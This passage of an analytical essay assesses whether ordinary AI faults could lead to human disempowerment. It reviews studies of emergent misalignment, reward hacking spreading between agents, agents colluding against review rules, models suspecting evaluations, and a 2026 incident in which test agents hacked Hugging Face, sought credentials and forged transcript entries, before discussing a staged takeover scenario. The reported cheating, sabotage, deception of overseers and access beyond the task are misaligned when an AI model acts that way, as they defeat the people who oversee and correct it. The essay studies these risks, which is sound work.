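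OpenAI's approach has relied more on what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set levels of dangerous capability called High and Critical. A model that reached High could not go on sale until OpenAI had sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and one that reached Critical needed safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* extends risk assessment to some models used only inside the company, where they might evade oversight. With thresholds like these, people know in advance which test result should lead to which action.

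Safety thresholds work only if companies keep to them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI called its safety rules outdated and said it would rewrite them, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal testing. Mowshowitz expects any leading company to find a way round a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, though he also expects companies to act when a model is plainly dangerous but still below it. Changing the rules after an incident can be sensible, but it makes it harder to tell whether the original rules worked.

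All these documents test claims that particular models are safe, which isn't quite the same as testing the widened argument. Refuting a safety claim wouldn't prove the argument, because Anthropic's pathways end in a higher risk of serious harm later, which is far short of permanent disempowerment. Nearly all the pathways also involve a model that acts deliberately and often secretly, so they are closer to the narrow argument. The main exception is a model that doesn't try very hard at safety research, which is an ordinary fault. None of the eight pathways covers an economy full of mildly misaligned systems, and one company's monitoring wouldn't reveal that.

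### What would count for or against each route

People could test the remaining routes if they said beforehand what they expected to see. Some routes are hard to test even when described in detail. If wages collapse only when automation is nearly complete, for example, high wages now are weak evidence against gradual disempowerment. The influence people have over governments that no longer need their work or taxes would be better evidence.

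Each observation below would shift confidence in a route but not prove or refute it. "Some other route" is not on the list because nobody knows what observations it would lead to.

| Route | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | Weaker systems try to deceive people or gain resources, and often fail | Monitoring that reliably catches planted examples finds no such attempts |
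| Destructive system | Destructive traits persist through long tasks and unrelated situations, and people put weapons or laboratories under AI control | Unwanted traits stay brief and tied to particular prompts as tasks get longer |
| Gradual disempowerment, aligned systems | Labour's share of income falls far below 60%, and governments start to ignore voters | Highly automated countries remain responsive to their voters |
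| Gradual disempowerment, mildly misaligned systems | The same faults survive several generations of models, and customers keep buying them | Faults shrink with each generation, or customers switch to better-aligned rivals |
| Accumulating disruptions | Each recovery from an AI-related shock is slower or less complete than the last | Societies recover fully and are better prepared for the next shock |
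| Selection for power | Systems that gather resources beyond their task spread faster than obedient ones | Companies and customers keep dropping such systems, even when they are profitable |

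## What the misbehaviour of current systems shows about the step

Few people still doubt that AI models can be misaligned, so more examples add little to an argument for disempowerment. Evidence is more useful when it shows whether ordinary faults become harmful, last, spread between systems or lead models to gather power, and whether people can correct them.

### From a narrow fault to a broad one

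Flattery and laziness don't threaten humanity's future, so the widened argument works only if mild faults can get worse. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found one way this can happen. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user it was insecure, then asked it eight selected questions unrelated to programming. The retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, saying for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

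In another version of the training data, the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, and the model didn't develop the broader misbehaviour. The code was just as insecure, so the model trained on the original data seems to have learned what sort of assistant would give such code to an unsuspecting user. That fits Amodei's view that training selects among humanlike characters.

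However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would draw bad answers after it. A model that endorses slavery in one answer and behaves normally in the next four has a worse fault than laziness, but it doesn't obviously have a goal.

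Betley and colleagues also chose bad training data on purpose. Anthropic's 2025 experiment on cheating, which Amodei cited, is closer to what could happen by accident. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that researchers gave the model hints about ways to cheat before training it in real programming environments. Besides cheating, the model began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned, though nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment.

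This experiment is the best evidence so far that an ordinary fault can turn into a dangerous one. But the hints made cheating much more likely, and according to mez-coder's summary *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, two models that Anthropic had released, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed no misalignment on the same tests. This suggests that such faults often don't become dangerous.

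Thorstad asks for evidence of misalignment strong enough to make a system disempower humanity, and neither study provides it. A model can say that AI should rule people without trying to make it happen, and sabotaging one piece of software is much less extreme than trying to rule people.

### Consistent and random errors

A destructive impulse that vanishes on the next attempt is unlikely to take over anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of what models get wrong is consistent. They ran each model on the same question, usually at least 30 times, and split its error into two parts:

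error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when the mistakes are entirely consistent, to 1, when they are entirely random.

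The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on tasks that included multiple-choice science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more random their errors became. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, the errors in the long attempts were still much more random, even though both were about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

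Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors became more random, if anything, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

If they are right, Amodei's exterminator becomes less likely and a series of damaging accidents more likely. But error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and this can mislead. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 20, for an incoherence of 40%. A larger model has a squared bias of 5 and a variance of 10, for an incoherence of 67%. The larger model is more of a "hot mess" by this measure, even though it has much less of both kinds of error. Someone worried about misaligned goals would want to know the size of the bias, which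 is the consistent part of the error, and the ratio doesn't give it.

A bigger limitation, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that their tasks had clear right answers and, they believe, the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They fear that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong target more reliably. Specification gaming arises when developers reward the wrong thing, so the study is least informative about one of the most common kinds of misalignment.

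The measure can also miss a stable aim. If a model's only aim were to pass a test, it might try a different trick on every attempt, and its varied results would look incoherent.

One of the study's smaller results concerns whether the faults of many systems add up. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. Averaging 32 answers reduces the variance to about 3% of its original size. So random faults tend to cancel out if people can compare answers before acting on them, while shared faults don't. Averaging doesn't help once an agent has acted, for example by deleting a database.

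### Cheating that spreads

A fault in one system can spread if other systems copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, with predictions registered in advance. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by cheating in a way its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was broken.

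When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Among agents who saw in the record that the automated check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

That 94% comes from a single model. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three OpenAI models:

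| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

Catching cheats didn't stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record copied it. Vaid thinks acceptance works as a kind of permission, since agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted. But the record also showed agents how to pass the faulty test. Honest code always failed it, so a teammate's cheat was the only example of code that passed.

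The habit was fairly fragile. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but when the agents moved to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. The cheating seems to depend mostly on what an agent has just read, which developers can clear.

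Honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning from an honest teammate, and only 2 after a second warning. Warnings worked much less well once the record showed the cheat as accepted.

Other experiments suggest that groups can make agents follow their rules less strictly, though this doesn't hold for every model. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test by AE Studio in which agents had to guard a secret token while other agents on a forum offered help in exchange for it. The agents guarding the token gave it away in 15% of 181 trials, compared with 2% on an ordinary forum. GPT-6.1 Sol refused every such request in its 50 trials.

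Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* reports a stronger effect in a study from Stanford and Georgia Tech. Pairs of agents checked each other's work under a rule that they must see the complete log before approving it, but a message limit made it impossible to send the log. Pairs from ten leading models colluded to ignore the rule in 94% of sequences (unrelated to Vaid's 94%). This is less serious than it sounds, because the agents had done between 85% and 94% of the tasks correctly, so following the rule would mostly have meant rejecting good work.

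This evidence supports the widened argument in one respect. If people or automated checks reward faulty work, other systems may copy the fault without planning to, much as mildly misaligned systems do in the more worrying version of gradual disempowerment. But the differences between models are evidence against Amodei's fear that similar training methods would make every company's systems fail in the same way. Vaid also notes that another study found an earlier Claude model much more prone to copying cheats than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on how the test is set up.

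### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, examine what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The researchers had six days, so they relied heavily on AI systems to read the material, and they warn that those systems made mistakes.

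OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and set up a message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of those involved were copies of one internal model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes this model as a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

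The agents could have passed without stealing the answers, because within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they wrongly believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got each answer, and they spent days trying to learn how it worked in order to deceive it. The attack grew out of that effort.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or credentials. An agent could have several reasons. The investigators didn't have time to check the classification carefully.

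Cal Newport, a computer scientist, wrote about the incident before the investigators had published. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, he argues that there was no rogue agent, because ExploitGym systems are meant to break into servers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's carelessness. In an article on her university's website, Ann Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, similarly blames poor scoring and poor detection of the agents' actions, and sees no sign of malicious intentions.

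Both are right that OpenAI created a strong temptation and guarded against it poorly. But the transcripts make it hard to treat the attack as an innocent misunderstanding. Agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." They were misaligned by any ordinary definition, whether or not they acted with malice.

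ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, uses a more helpful distinction. On this view the agents were misaligned in their means, since they broke rules to reach the goal they had been given, but not in their ends, since they wanted nothing else. ndurner also passes on a comment by the researcher Herbie Bradley that reward hacking of this kind doesn't imply instrumental convergence.

The distinction is less reassuring than it sounds, because instrumental convergence is a thesis about means. These agents were trying to pass a test, and many of them sought credentials and computing infrastructure to do so. By 13 July some had obtained administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's internal systems. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the EA Forum, lists "instrumentally seeking more capabilities" among their actions.

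So the attack was power-seeking in the broad sense, and a fairly ordinary fault produced it. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* suggests that the fault was reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it thinks its grader will reward. OpenAI and Apollo Research had seen this tendency in earlier experiments, though the post says those experiments don't prove that it caused the attack.

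The agents' behaviour wasn't power-seeking on anything like the scale that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires. The investigators describe no plan to control people. One agent refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first accepted this. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing, or ended their runs early, to gather information for the others. Theorists usually expect a power-seeking system to protect itself, although some of these agents gave up little because they had little time left or thought they had already failed.

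Training may partly explain why the agents cooperated. OpenAI says it sometimes lets models delegate work to other agents, and Redwood Research suggests that training for this may have taught them to comply with requests from any other agent. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* urges caution about treating this as evidence of contagion, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

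The incident therefore supports half of the widened argument. It shows that an ordinary desire to pass a test can lead to serious misbehaviour, so the argument doesn't need to assume strange or grand ambitions. But the misbehaviour became serious because the system gathered access, and the widened argument was meant not to rely on that mechanism.

### How well people correct the faults

OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). None of the agents told anyone. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found three to six in which an agent even considered alerting a human. OpenAI said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, about two months before the attack.

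The agents also tampered with the records that people would use to investigate them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The entries investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents meant to fool the automated scorer and rarely reasoned about deceiving people, but the same technique could also deceive an investigator.

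AE Studio's agents were more forthcoming, at least when asked. Of the 43 that gave away the secret token to join the forum, only 8 told their users unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when asked directly. People can therefore correct such behaviour if they suspect it and ask.

Once developers know about a fault, telling the model to stop may not be enough. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports one set of tests in which a model cheated 80% of the time with the original prompt, and just as often when the prompt added "Please do not cheat." Asking it to use only the methods the designer intended raised the figure to 95%. More training can also leave part of a fault in place. In Anthropic's experiment on cheating, standard training with human feedback made the model behave well in conversation but left it misaligned when programming.

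Even so, newer models have improved greatly on some measures. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside a test environment, which Anthropic had deliberately weakened, in 39% of scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%. *Overview*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, says that destructive actions fell to 0.8% from 25% two generations before.

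These figures are evidence against the view that faults survive from one generation to the next, but they don't show that the danger has fallen as much as the failure rate. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be both its best-aligned model and the one that posed the greatest alignment risk, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. The failure rate fell about thirteenfold, from 39% to 3.1%. If each failure became thirteen times as harmful, or people used the model for thirteen times as many risky tasks, the expected harm would be about the same as before.

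It is also unclear how far the figures apply outside tests. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

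A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 50% of the time when it doesn't, and suspects a test in 96% of cases. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 50% = about 3%

A model that misbehaves in 3% of tests could therefore misbehave half the time in real use, or it could equally misbehave 3% of the time whatever it suspects. A model can wonder whether it's being tested without acting any differently, so the 96% doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved well only because it suspected a test. But an earlier Anthropic test model did behave worse when it believed nobody was evaluating it. Data from real use, or from tests the model can't recognise, would be much better evidence than another low score on a test it can recognise.

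### How far this is from disempowerment

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She is thinking mainly of how many agents there were and how cooperative, ambitious and deceptive they were. She expects that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company.

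In her scenario, the hidden agents would weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. The company would keep handing them work until they controlled its operations and the development of future AI. By then, governments and armies might depend completely on these systems, so the agents could seize power by force. She calls this plausible and worries that later agents will be better at hiding evidence of what they do, so people may not get such a clear warning again.

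Being halfway there in this sense doesn't mean that a takeover has a 50% chance. Her sequence has roughly five stages, which are a secret foothold, weakened monitoring, recruitment of newer models, control of the company, and dependent governments. If each stage has a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all five is about 3%, and if each has an 80% chance, it is about 33%. We can't tell from the July transcripts which figure is closer to the truth, because they contain no information about how much governments will come to depend on AI, and little about what agents would do with a secret foothold.

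Cotra's sequence is also a version of the narrow argument, since the agents seek power over people at nearly every stage. The evidence for routes without power-seeking ends at a much earlier stage. Betley's model mostly said alarming things. Vaid's agents cheated on faulty programming tests, and the cheating mostly stopped when a fresh agent took over. Random errors may well cause accidents, but people usually recover from them. None of these experiments measured whether people were losing the means to correct AI systems, which would make the harm permanent.

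In July 2026 people still had those means. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access within days, and OpenAI deactivated the model that had led the attack.
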